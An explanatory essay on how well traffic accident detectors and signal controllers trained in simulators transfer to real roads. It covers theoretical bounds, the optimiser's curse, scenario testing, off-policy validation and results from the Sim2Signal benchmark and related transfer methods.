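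Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for any number of labels and a way to use it when the real frequencies are unknown. Their procedure starts from the training frequencies, corrects the rule's output for every new reading, takes the average of the corrected outputs as a better estimate of the frequencies, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10 per cent of the new data, the procedure gave an estimate of 14.7 per cent. Correcting the outputs with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent when they used the true frequency.

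An error of a few percentage points in an event's estimated frequency is harmless when the true figure is 10 per cent, but not when it is 0.01 per cent. An older method, which Saerens and colleagues use for comparison, estimates the frequency from how often the rule raises an alarm and from the rule's known error rates. A detector might find 61 per cent of accidents and raise a false alarm on 0.67 per cent of other readings, roughly as the Barcelona trees did. If one reading in 10,000 comes from an accident, 0.676 per cent of readings will trigger an alarm, compared with 0.670 per cent if there were no accidents. If the false alarm rate on the real road is 0.8 per cent and the agency still assumes 0.67, it will conclude that accidents are about 23 times as common as they are.

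Counting accidents in the operators' logs is better. Even a log with imprecise times can show that a road had 40 crashes last year. The correction therefore needs only a little historical data, which many agencies already have.

It also assumes that real accidents produce the same readings as simulated ones. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement, which is fair in their medical example because the same clinic can measure the same kind of patient in both data sets. It is uncertain whether the assumption holds for simulated crashes.

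### The domain adaptation bound

A more general result allows all three kinds of shift at once. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare a source, where labels are plentiful, with a target, where the rule has to work. For traffic, the source is the simulator and the target is the road. For every rule h that a learning program could produce,

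ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the rule's error on the road (the share of cases it classifies wrongly), and ε_S(h) is its error in the simulator, which anyone can measure by running more simulations.

The divergence d measures how different the simulated and real readings are, without regard to labels. Any two rules that the program could produce will disagree on some share of the simulated readings and some share of the real ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair of rules, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. Ben-David and colleagues approximate d by training a classifier to tell which source a reading came from. The estimate of ½d is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing, about 0.1, or 10 percentage points, if it is right 55 per cent of the time, and 1 if it is always right, which makes the bound useless. The estimate tends to be too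 low, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

When d is estimated from samples, the bound has an additional term, 4√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/p)) / m). Here m is the number of unlabelled readings from each source, v measures how flexible the rules are, and p is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With v = 10, p = 0.05 and 100,000 readings from each source, the term adds about 20 percentage points to the bound. With ten million readings it adds about 2. A road with 46 sections produces ten million readings in about five months, so an agency can make this term small by waiting. It would have to wait longer than the formula suggests, because successive readings overlap so much.

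The remaining term, λ, is the combined error of h*, the single rule with the lowest sum of simulator error and road error, so λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). Finding h* would require knowing all the true labels. If λ is large, no rule works in both places, and training in the simulator cannot produce a good detector.

Nobody can calculate λ from simulated data and unlabelled real readings. For example, a simulator's readings might match the road's perfectly, so that d is 0, with 1 per cent of snapshots in both places showing slow traffic at one section and fast traffic at the next. In the simulator an accident always causes this pattern, but on the road the cause is always a sharp bend after which drivers speed up. A rule that makes no errors in the simulator is then wrong on 1 per cent of real snapshots. Any other rule must also classify the pattern as an accident or not, so it is wrong in one of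 the two places, and λ is 1 per cent. If accidents caused the pattern on the road too, λ would be 0, but the detector readings would be the same. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that unlabelled target data cannot distinguish between joint distributions that produce the same readings.

Estimating λ therefore requires labelled cases from the road, including accidents. Ben-David and colleagues observe that with enough of these, there would be no need to adapt a rule from elsewhere. They set λ aside in their own experiments on product reviews, arguing that words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a kitchen appliance. A similar argument can be made for accident detection, since a blocked lane holds vehicles back on any road. It is plausible for a simple rule about slow and fast sections, but much weaker for a threshold such as 42.75.

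The bound is also less informative for accidents than for reviews, because it limits the share of all cases that a rule gets wrong, and accidents are rare. If they make up less than 1 per cent of cases, a detector could miss every one and still meet a bound of 1 per cent. An agency could instead apply the bound to a sample with equal numbers of readings from accidents and from other traffic, but it would then need to know which of its real readings came from accidents.

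Ben-David and colleagues found the bound useful for comparing sources but do not offer it as a numerical forecast. For some pairs of product types, the divergence alone exceeded one half. The further a source was from the target, the higher the error of the rule learned from it. An agency with several candidate simulators could compare them this way before labelling any accidents.

They also worked out how to combine many source examples with a few labelled target examples. The best mixture depends on A, the total distance between source and target, which includes λ. Once there are more than v/A² labelled target examples, adding any amount of source data makes the bound worse. With v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those in the review experiments, the limit is about 3,130 examples. Halving A quadruples the limit, so a closer source remains useful with more target examples. This is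 an argument for keeping simulated accidents but replacing simulated ordinary traffic with real data. A road produces 3,130 readings of ordinary traffic within hours but may take decades to produce as many crashes.

### The simulation lemma

A policy needs a different kind of result, because its actions affect what it observes next and errors can build up. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the difference between a policy's total reward in a simulator and its total reward in the real system. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to research from around 2002 on how a program can explore an unknown environment efficiently.

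The lemma measures the simulator's error one step at a time. For a given state and action, each possible event at the next step has a probability in the simulator and a probability in the real system. The total variation distance δ is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any event. If the chance that the queue will exceed 20 vehicles at the next step is 5 per cent in the simulator and 6 per cent in the real system, and no other event has a larger difference, then δ is 0.01. Lobel and Parr use the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states, which is twice δ.

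If the simulator computes rewards correctly and every reward lies between 0 and 1, the classical lemma is

difference in total reward ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

With a discount γ of 0.99, the highest possible total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 99. A policy could therefore score nearly 100 in a simulator that is wrong by one percentage point per step and close to zero on the road.

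That figure is too pessimistic even as a worst case. The classical proof lets the simulator go wrong by another percentage point at every step, so after 100 steps it has used up all the probability there is, and it goes on subtracting. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. At least 99 per cent remains after one step, 98 per cent after two and 37 per cent after 100. Their bound is

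difference in total reward ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which gives about 49.7 for the same numbers. They also prove that no lower bound is possible without further assumptions.

The example in their proof shows what a loss of that size requires. It has two states, one with a reward of 1 at every step and one with no reward. In one version, the system stays in the good state for ever. In the other, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into the bad state, which it can never leave. The equivalent at a junction would be a simulator without gridlock and a street where gridlock eventually sets in and never ends.

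Real gridlock ends, and if each blockage lasted ten steps on average before the junction returned to normal, the same calculation would give a loss of about 8 instead of 50. Actual errors are also unlikely to do the most possible damage at every step. Some make the street look worse than it is, some cancel out, and many don't affect the score, for example when a car arrives in the left lane instead of the right. The lemma's worst case is therefore a poor guide to how a typical policy will do.

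The lemma is also hard to apply to traffic in practice, because total variation treats a junction with one car a metre further on as a different state. Small errors for single cars can therefore add up. With 300 cars and an independent error of 1 per cent for each, δ can reach 95 per cent, even if the queues are nearly the same length. A modeller could describe the state more coarsely, for instance by queue lengths, but δ must then hold for every such state, including the minutes after a crash, for which there are hardly any measurements, so an average error from ordinary days is not enough.

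The lemma concerns one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that the limit is twice as high for how far a policy trained in a simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real street, because the simulator may overrate the policy it selects and underrate the best one. In the example, the limit becomes about 99.5 out of 100, so with a simulator error of 1 per cent per step there is practically no guarantee that the selected policy will come close to the best one.

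*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) bounds the loss from direct transfer, or using the simulator's best policy without adapting it. In a task with a fixed number of steps H, the policy falls short of the best possible result by at most 2H² times the simulator's error. An hour of signal decisions every ten seconds has 360 steps, so the multiplier is 259,200. The paper also constructs a case in which two different real systems are equally consistent with the simulator. In that case, starting from the simulator's policy and exploring at random requires a number of trials that grows exponentially with H to do better than the simulator's error allows.

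More encouraging results depend on assumptions about how the simulator can be wrong. In domain randomisation, developers vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) analyses the policy that does best on average when the simulator is drawn at random from a family and the policy is not given its identity. If the family is finite or varies smoothly, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Roughly speaking, a policy with a memory can use the traffic it has observed to identify the simulator. But the real street has to be a member of the family. Varying drivers' reaction times may cover a city whose drivers are slow to move off, but it does not cover one where pedestrians cross on red unless the simulator includes pedestrians.

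### How optimisation selects a simulator's errors

The simulation lemma treats the simulator's error as unrelated to the choice of policy. In practice, developers keep the policy that scores best in the simulator, and a policy can score well by benefiting from the simulator's mistakes.

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. In the simplest case, someone compares equally good options whose estimated values are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors. The option with the highest estimate probably has a favourable error. James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated that the best-looking of three options appears, on average, better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54 (reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*).

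For example, suppose ten signal controllers would each cut delay on the street by 20 per cent, and the simulator's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The controller that scores best in the simulator will appear, on average, to cut delay by about 27.7 per cent. Its developers should therefore expect a smaller cut on the street than in the simulator, even if they made no mistake in the comparison.

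In this example, it doesn't matter which controller is chosen, because all ten are equally good. When the options differ in true value, the choice matters and the curse is weaker. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option gets the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. Their original article gave 0.22 because of an error in their simulation model.

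The assumption of independent errors is questionable when all ten controllers are tested in one simulator. If simulated drivers move off too quickly at green, all ten look better than they are. This shared error does not help any of them win, so it adds nothing to the curse. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess falls by half, from 7.7 to about 3.9 percentage points, because only the errors that differ between controllers affect the selection. The winner may still fall short of its estimate by much more than that because of the shared error.

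Reinforcement learning makes the selection stronger because it searches through an enormous number of policies. The best of a thousand independent options would look about 3.2 standard deviations too good by chance. Training also changes the policy step by step in whatever direction raises the simulated score, whether through better control or a quirk such as SUMO's teleporting of stuck cars.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimisation bias and shows that randomising the simulator does not remove it. The average score over a sample of randomised simulators is an unbiased estimate for any policy chosen in advance. But a policy trained on that sample fits those particular simulators, so its average score on them is too high. The bias remains even if the simulator's parameters are right on average.

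One remedy is to discount high scores by pulling every estimate towards the average for comparable options. Smith and Winkler's original article and another from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis for this, according to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If the true values of controllers vary as much as the estimation errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. For signal controllers, the only good source would be a record of how earlier simulated gains turned out on real streets.

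*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes ranking finished policies by a worst-case estimate, which is the least favourable average across all distributions of outcomes within a chosen distance of the simulator's. The paper offers a proof that this estimate predicts real performance better than the simulated score does. That can only be true if the simulated score was too favourable, which is the more likely case after optimisation. Users have to choose the distance by judging how faithful their simulator is, so some of the original problem remains.

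Retesting the rule that scored best also helps, as long as the new test does not share the errors that affected the choice. Rerunning the same simulator with new random numbers removes only the effect of lucky runs.

### How many scenarios are enough

To test a detector or controller thoroughly, a developer may list the factors that could matter, such as the accident's position, the number of blocked lanes, its duration, the time of day, the weather and the share of lorries. If each of these six factors has five levels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At two minutes per run, trying each combination once takes about 22 days on one computer. Adding a seventh factor, also with five levels, would increase that to about 109 days.

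Developers can avoid most of this effort if they mainly expect problems from two factors acting together, because 25 runs can include every pair of levels for all six factors. But a failure that occurs only when a long blockage, heavy rain and many lorries coincide could still go unnoticed.

Testing can also estimate how often a rule fails. If the rule fails in a randomly drawn scenario with probability q, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 15,625 runs, the limit is 0.019 per cent, or one failure in about 5,200 scenarios.

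This limit holds only for the distribution from which the developer drew the scenarios. Suppose each combination was equally likely in every draw. By chance, 15,625 draws would leave out about 37 per cent of the combinations. If the rule always fails in three of the combinations, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of the three was drawn. On the road, these three might be the usual kind of winter crash and make up 5 per cent of all accidents. The rule would then fail in one accident out of 20, although the limit from the test was one in 5,200.

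Running the simulator more times does not correct for a factor that it omits, such as drivers who slow down to look at a crash on the opposite carriageway. The calculated limit on the failure rate keeps falling towards zero as runs are added, but the failure rate on the road does not change.

Random draws are also inefficient when failures are concentrated in rare scenarios. The standard remedy is importance sampling, in which the tester draws rare scenarios more often than they occur and weights each result by the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose one accident in 1,000 blocks two lanes in heavy rain. The tester simulates such accidents in 500 of 1,000 runs, and the detector fails in 100 of those 500. Each of these failures has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so together they add 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02 per cent, to the overall failure rate. Ordinary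 sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 such failures.

The other 500 runs still matter because, even if none of them fails, the failure rate in ordinary accidents could be as high as 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which is 30 times the contribution of the rare ones. A tester who concentrates on rare accidents may learn little about the common ones.

The weights also depend on real frequencies, which no simulator can supply. If historical records contain 3 such crashes among 3,000, the best estimate of their frequency is one in 1,000, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 4,800 to one in 340. Their contribution to the failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.06 per cent, and more simulation would not narrow that range.

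### Testing a policy on data from the current controller

Engineers can use the same kind of weighting to test a policy on real data before installing it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) assumes that a safe controller is already running. Its method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in a simulator, freezes it, and then uses the current controller's records to estimate how well the candidate would have performed in the real system.

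Each recorded action gets a weight equal to the probability that the candidate rule would have chosen it, divided by the probability that the current controller chose it. If the current controller had a 50 per cent chance of giving the main road green and the candidate would have had an 80 per cent chance, that decision has a weight of 1.6. The weights for successive decisions are multiplied together. A cost that follows ten such decisions is therefore multiplied by about 110, since the candidate would have reached that situation about 110 times as often.

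Dejavu calculates an upper limit for the candidate's expected cost and approves the candidate if the limit is low enough. Developers can check the limit as often as they like while data come in, because it is calculated to allow for repeated checks. They also cap the probability of ever approving an unsafe policy, for example at 5 per cent. In the simplest version, the first test may use half of this allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. Dejavu wastes less data by passing the allowance of a successful test on to later tests.

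The guarantee holds however poor the simulator is, but a poor simulator produces candidates that need more real data to pass, or that never pass. Tangri and Calliess tested the theory on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators and report results that support it. The method is a considerable advance on the worst-case bounds of the simulation lemma, but it replaces assumptions about the simulator with requirements on the current controller and its data.

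The current controller must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. A fixed timetable never deviates from its schedule, so its records contain no other actions. The candidate must also stay close to the current controller, or the multiplied weights become enormous. Dejavu caps them, and if the cap takes effect, the candidate looks better than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a check for this. The capped weights should average 1 at every step, and a lower average is a warning.

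They define safety as keeping the expected cost below a limit. This suits a cost that arises every day, such as long queues on a side street, better than one that arises once a year. A controller that makes things much worse after every serious crash can still meet this definition if such crashes are rare enough for the expected cost to stay below the limit.

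## Experiments in which a second simulator stands in for the real road

Researchers can test a controller against unfamiliar drivers and sensors without putting it on a street. They train it in one simulator, then run it in a second one that stands in for the real road. The second simulator follows different rules, and the researchers have deliberately altered it. Because they control it completely, they can introduce one difference at a time and measure how much it worsens the controller's performance.

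Al Rafi and colleagues used this design for their benchmark, Sim2Signal. They train controllers in CityFlow, then run them in SUMO with a change to one of the four parts of the Markov decision process: observation, action, transition or reward. They apply 33 such settings to ten road networks, which have 1 to 16 signals each and come from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. They tried 18 mitigation methods, which aim to reduce the resulting loss of performance, on two learned controllers: a deep Q-network (DQN) and PressLight, which learns to balance the queues on the roads into and out of a junction.

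### Matching the two simulators

Before introducing any changes, the team adjusted the vehicles' parameters until a trained controller produced nearly the same average travel time and the same number of completed trips in both simulators. They did this so they could attribute any later loss in performance to a particular change. After the adjustment, average travel times still differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds, with a median of 9.

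The benchmark's main score is the average travel time in SUMO minus that in CityFlow, so it includes this difference. At the single junction in Cologne, for example, the DQN controller's gap was already 13.3 seconds before the team added any noise, and 13.7 seconds with slightly noisy sensors.

The simulators match less closely than these figures suggest. During training, the team saved several versions of each controller and chose one that performed similarly in both simulators. A version that exploited a quirk of CityFlow would have done worse in SUMO, so the team would probably have rejected it. A developer working with a real street could make that choice only by trying several controllers in traffic. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much performance controllers lose when they move to a different simulator.

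The simulators still give very different results for a fixed timetable. At the single Hangzhou junction, with the same roads and demand, a timetable with 30-second phases gave an average travel time of 277 seconds in SUMO but about 552 in CityFlow. Al Rafi and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the simulators' results diverge under congestion. Their calibration matched the results for one controller that kept queues short, but the results still differ when queues get long, as they do under a failing controller.

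### Faulty detectors and short detection zones

For the observation tests, the team corrupted the readings in SUMO in three ways. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3, 5, 10 or 20 to the vehicle counts. They gave each lane's detector a 5, 20, 50 or 70 per cent chance of being dead, which meant it reported zero for the whole hour. They also limited the detection zone, hiding all vehicles more than 100, 50, 20 or 10 metres from the stop line. Four more settings combined all three problems.

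Some of these levels are stress tests, but others occur in ordinary operation. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest lost an average of 29 per cent of their measurements. Detector loops in the road surface cover between a few metres and about 35 metres, and video detectors reach about 60 metres.

The table gives results for the DQN controller under direct transfer (no adaptation to SUMO). Gaps are in seconds of average travel time. Each row covers 40 combinations of network and severity. The fourth column counts the combinations in which the controller was slower than the fixed timetable, which uses no detectors. The last column counts the combinations in which all six mitigation methods did worse than no mitigation.

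| Problem with the readings | Smallest and largest gap | Median gap | Slower than the timetable | Every method worse than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5.5 to 1,331 | 102 | 18 | 5 |
| Limited detection zone | 3.8 to 2,373 | 322 | 26 | 1 |
| Dead detectors | 7.2 to 2,381 | 69 | 19 | 17 |
| All three combined | 14 to 1,723 | 252 | 29 | 3 |

The mildest case was the single Hangzhou junction with a 100-metre zone, where the average trip took 118 seconds instead of 114. The worst was the single junction in Bullhead City where half or more of the detectors were likely to be not working. Average travel time there rose from about 2 minutes to almost 42, and only 53 vehicles completed their trips in an hour. With the timetable, the average trip at the same junction took about 3 minutes.

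Limited detection zones probably deserve the most attention, because they worsen performance the most at realistic levels. With a 20-metre zone, the median gap was 343 seconds, and the controller was slower than the timetable on seven of the ten networks. A stationary car takes up about 5 metres in the calibrated simulation, so a 20-metre zone holds four. The controller therefore gets the same reading from a queue of four cars as from a queue of forty, although it learned in CityFlow to respond to them differently. With 20 per cent of detectors likely to be dead, the median gap was only 48 seconds, and the controller was slower than the timetable on three networks.

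Al Rafi and colleagues also ran MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues upstream and downstream. With noisy detectors, MaxPressure had shorter travel times than the DQN controller in 29 of the 40 combinations, but with dead detectors it did so in only 15. This is probably because random errors change from one decision to the next, so a mistake is soon corrected, while a dead detector makes a lane look empty for the whole hour. MaxPressure then leaves that lane's queue out when it chooses which phase gets green. At the three Cologne junctions, with a 5 per cent failure rate, its average travel time was 1,257 seconds, compared with 144 for the DQN controller.

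### Reconstructing readings and randomising faults

Al Rafi and colleagues repaired bad detector readings before the controller used them. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and trained it to turn corrupted readings into cleaner ones. They then froze the network and placed it between the detectors and the policy, which trained on the repaired readings.

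This reconstruction method had the lowest median gap of the six. For the DQN controller, it improved on direct transfer in 31 of the 40 combinations with noise and 32 of the 40 with a limited detection zone, but only 18 of the 40 with dead detectors. A dead detector's reading of zero is hard to repair because it is also the correct reading for an empty lane, so the network has to estimate from the other lanes whether the detector is dead or the lane is empty.

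In four of the other methods, the policy acts on the compressed version itself. These methods train a network to describe the traffic in a few numbers that should stay the same whether or not the readings are corrupted. They come from image recognition, where a picture of a cup contains enough redundant detail to identify the cup in poor lighting. Readings from a junction with a dozen lanes contain much less redundancy. Across both controllers, all four methods had higher medians than reconstruction.

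The sixth method is domain randomisation. In every training episode, the team drew a new detection zone between 1 and 100 metres, a new noise level between 1.5 and 5 and a new failure rate between 10 and 30 per cent. Randomisation cut the gap from 1,167 seconds to 15 with the heaviest noise at the single Bullhead City junction, but raised it from 6 seconds to 124 with a 100-metre zone at the single Ingolstadt junction.

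The training ranges may explain part of this. Every simulated junction used in training had both noise and a risk of dead detectors, so every test with only one kind of fault was outside the training range. In the three of four combined settings that were inside it, randomisation improved on direct transfer in 19 of 30 cases, compared with 13 of 40 when dead detectors were the only fault. This fits the theoretical result that randomisation works if the real system belongs to the family of simulators used in training, but 19 of 30 is still a poor result for a method tested on the faults it was trained to handle.

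Mitigation did harm most clearly when detectors were dead. On six of the ten networks, no method improved on direct transfer at a failure rate of 20 per cent, which is about the rate in the Barcelona system. At the single junction in Tempe, with a 50 per cent failure rate, direct transfer had a gap of 12 seconds, while the six methods had gaps of 90 to 342 seconds. The methods did this badly even though the comparison favoured them, since their figures are averages over the five best of up to 100 evaluations in SUMO and direct transfer was evaluated only once.

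A road agency would also have to choose one method in advance. The last column of the table is calculated as if the agency already knew which of the six would do best on its network, so the chance of making things worse is higher in practice.

### Sensor failures and demand surges in an earlier study

Researchers tested learned controllers against this kind of trouble well before Sim2Signal, though usually in one simulator. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) studied demand surges, incidents that reduce a road's capacity, and sensor failures at a single four-way junction in AIMSUN. They took the demand from detector data recorded at a real junction with the same layout on a weekday morning without disruption. To imitate an event about to start north of the junction, for example, they doubled northbound traffic during the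 second and third hours of a four-hour simulation. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the learned controller with an optimised timetable and with actuated control.

Rodrigues and Azevedo designed the controller to cope with broken sensors. For each phase, it observed only the longest queue in any of the lanes that the phase serves. If two lanes have queues of 8 and 6 cars and the detector for the longer one fails, the observation drops to 6, a value the controller has already encountered. The controller could also observe how long ago each phase last had a green light, which requires no road sensor, so a side street with dead detectors would still look overdue after a few minutes. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the neural network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one input. They call dropout a key ingredient for coping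 with sensor failures.

*Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) reports that a controller trained with sensor failures can be quite robust to such failures and to demand surges. It notes that methods for filling in missing readings do not address surges, and that the earlier findings on robustness came from small networks.

That conclusion is more optimistic than the results for domain randomisation in Sim2Signal, where training with failures often made performance worse. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller had observations that a dead detector could not erase, such as the time since the last green, and this seems a better explanation than the training alone. It would also be easy to check, since any signal controller has that information. But their tests used AIMSUN's simulated drivers throughout,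 so they cannot show whether the design would also work if drivers behaved differently.

### Predicting traffic during a delay

Many real signals show a countdown before they change, so a phase that the controller requests now may start 20 seconds later. Al Rafi and colleagues tested delays of 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds. The controller made a decision every 10 seconds, so two to six requests were always waiting to take effect, depending on the delay.

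A controller trained without delay handles delay badly. Suppose it detects 12 cars on the main road and requests a green light. Ten seconds later the cars are still there, so it repeats the request. The green light starts after 20 seconds and continues until the repeated requests have run out, even if the main road has emptied and a queue has formed on the side street. The controller then reacts to the side street, again too late. Delay had the highest median gap of any type of change in the benchmark.

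The delay before a request takes effect was also the easiest to correct. Delayed-Q trains a forward model, which predicts the next state of the junction from the current state and an action. For example, if there are 12 cars on the main road and 3 on the side road, and the requests still waiting are green for the side road and then green for the main road, the model might predict 14 and 0 cars after the first request and 6 and 1 after the second. The controller then chooses a phase for 6 and 1 cars, which is roughly the traffic there will be when its choice takes effect. PRLight, a related method, predicts in one step what the traffic will be after the countdown.

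Both methods closed most of the gap, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the real one was as long as 60. Oblivious-Q, which trained with the delay but chose its actions from the current readings, closed little of it. Training with the delay was not enough, so the benefit must come from the prediction.

This result is more likely to hold on a real street than most others in the benchmark. The signal equipment determines the length of the countdown, so an agency can look it up or measure it with a stopwatch. The prediction still depends on how quickly cars leave the queue, which the forward model learned in simulation. But an error of one or two cars over 20 seconds matters less than acting on readings that are 20 seconds old.

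### Action shielding

Real signals also forbid some phase changes. The networks from Tempe and Bullhead City include actual signal plans in the format of the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association, with minimum and maximum green times and tables of permitted changes. Some settings forbid about 43 per cent of the changes that CityFlow allows. In the strictest setting, each phase can be followed by only one other.

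When an untreated controller requests a forbidden change, the signal drops the request and keeps the current phase. The controller may keep requesting the forbidden phase while cars wait for another phase that the rules allow. Action shielding prevents this by removing forbidden phases from the list before the controller chooses. If the controller ranks the left-turn phase first, the side road second and the main road third, and the rules forbid the left turn, the signal switches to the side road. With this simple safeguard, the controller needs no retraining.

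The loss from forbidden changes was among the smallest in the benchmark, and adding a shield reduced it further for every method the team tested with one. Domain randomisation with a shield did best. It was trained with random rule tables that forbade 20 to 45 per cent of the otherwise permitted changes in each episode.

The benchmark contains methods that handled delays and forbidden changes across all the networks and settings tested. Both mismatches are in the signal equipment, which follows written rules. Al Rafi and colleagues found no such method for mismatches in observation, transition or reward.

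### Grounded action transformation

The transition tests changed how vehicles move. In the snow setting, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, brake more gently and keep longer distances from each other. A car starting from a standstill then needs about 11 seconds to cover 30 metres instead of about 5, so a ten-second green light is no longer long enough to let it through.

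An obvious remedy is to adjust the simulator's parameters until its vehicles move like those on the target road, and one of the methods in Sim2Signal does this. Grounded action transformation, which comes from robotics, leaves the simulator as it is and changes what the simulator does with the policy's actions:

1. The developer runs the current policy in the target system and records each state, the action taken and the state that followed.
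2. A forward model learns from these records to predict what an action will lead to in the target system.
3. An inverse model learns from runs of the simulator which action leads from one given state to another there.
4. When the policy chooses an action in further training, the forward model predicts the result in the target system, and the inverse model looks for the action that would produce the same result in the simulator.
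5. The simulator carries out this substituted action, while the policy learns as if its own choice had led to the result.

For example, the policy gives a green light to 12 cars on the main road. In the simulator, 5 would get across, but the forward model predicts that only 3 would in snow. The inverse model finds another phase that lets 3 across in the simulator, perhaps because it serves only one of the lanes. The simulator runs that phase instead, leaving 9 cars, and the policy learns that a green light for the main road clears 3 cars. On the target road, the policy's actions take effect unchanged.

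The example also suggests why the method may suit robots better than traffic signals. A robot can push a little less hard, so an action nearly always has a close substitute. A signal has perhaps eight phases, and there may be none that lets exactly 3 cars across. In Sim2Signal, plain grounded action transformation recovered almost none of the loss from changed driving, while four other methods each recovered about the same moderate amount.

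The forward model can also be wrong about situations that are rare in the records, and substituting an action based on a wrong prediction makes the simulator less realistic. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called UGAT, in which the model gives each substituted action an uncertainty score. The simulator uses the substitute only if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise uses the policy's original action. After each round of training, the threshold moves to the average of the recent scores, so the method doesn't become stricter or more lenient as the model improves.

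Da and colleagues trained traffic-signal policies in CityFlow and tested them in SUMO with four settings for vehicle loads and weather. Average travel time in CityFlow was 111 seconds. With direct transfer to SUMO, it rose to 159 seconds for lightly loaded lorries and 332 seconds in snow. Their transfer method, UGAT, reduced the gap in every setting, by 19 to 30 per cent.

When Da and colleagues removed the uncertainty check in the light-load setting, the gap was 45 seconds, compared with 33 for the full method and 48 for direct transfer. Most of the benefit therefore came from the check, which determines when not to substitute an action. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 39 seconds, but one of 0.2 gave 69, which was worse than no mitigation. This is unexpected, because a threshold of 0.2 rejects more substitutes and should bring the result closer to that of direct transfer. With only three runs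 per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Asking a language model about the weather

A forward model needs records of the conditions it has to predict, and a city may have few records of traffic in heavy snow. Da, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap with general knowledge from the language model GPT-4 in *Prompt to Transfer*. Their method, PromptGAT, prompts GPT-4 with the weather, the type of road and the number of vehicles in a lane to get typical values for acceleration, braking, emergency braking and the delay before a waiting car moves off. These estimates become additional inputs to the forward model.

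GPT-4's estimates followed the same trend as the values the researchers had set in SUMO. This shows that the estimates were similar to the researchers' assumptions about driving in snow, but the experiment did not measure real drivers. The table compares the methods by how many seconds longer the average travel time was in SUMO than in CityFlow.

| Setting in SUMO | Direct transfer | Plain grounded action transformation | PromptGAT | UGAT |
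|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly loaded vehicles | 47.7 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 33.5 |
| Heavily loaded vehicles | 66.0 | 69.4 | 63.1 | 53.5 |
| Rain | 94.6 | 103.1 | 87.3 | 72.0 |
| Snow | 221.3 | 207.5 | 199.1 | 173.0 |

PromptGAT closed between 4 and 10 per cent of the gap. Over five runs, its results had standard deviations of 6 to 23 seconds, about as large as the improvements or larger. The uncertainty check in UGAT helped more, and a developer could apparently combine it with PromptGAT.

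Both methods, like most others for the transition gap, need data from the target environment. In Sim2Signal, which tested UGAT but not PromptGAT, UGAT used 100 episodes in SUMO, each an hour of traffic. On a real street, this would mean 100 hours under a controller still in training, which would take about five months if the agency allowed it only during the weekday morning peak. Da and colleagues point out that existing records could replace these runs. But records from signals on a fixed timetable lack the unusual phase choices where the forward model most needs to be accurate.

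### When the city's objective differs from the training score

In the reward tests, SUMO scored the controller on a different objective from the one used in training. One setting changed only the weights on queues, delay and waiting time. The others put most of the weight on carbon dioxide, fairness between approaches or safety, none of which was part of the training objective.

SUMO's vehicles do not normally crash, so the team measured safety by counting near-crashes. A vehicle counted if, at current speeds, it would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds. For example, a car 12 metres behind another and 9 metres per second faster would count, because it would reach the other in 1.3 seconds. This measure covers only rear-end conflicts, and the team did not evaluate crossing or merging traffic.

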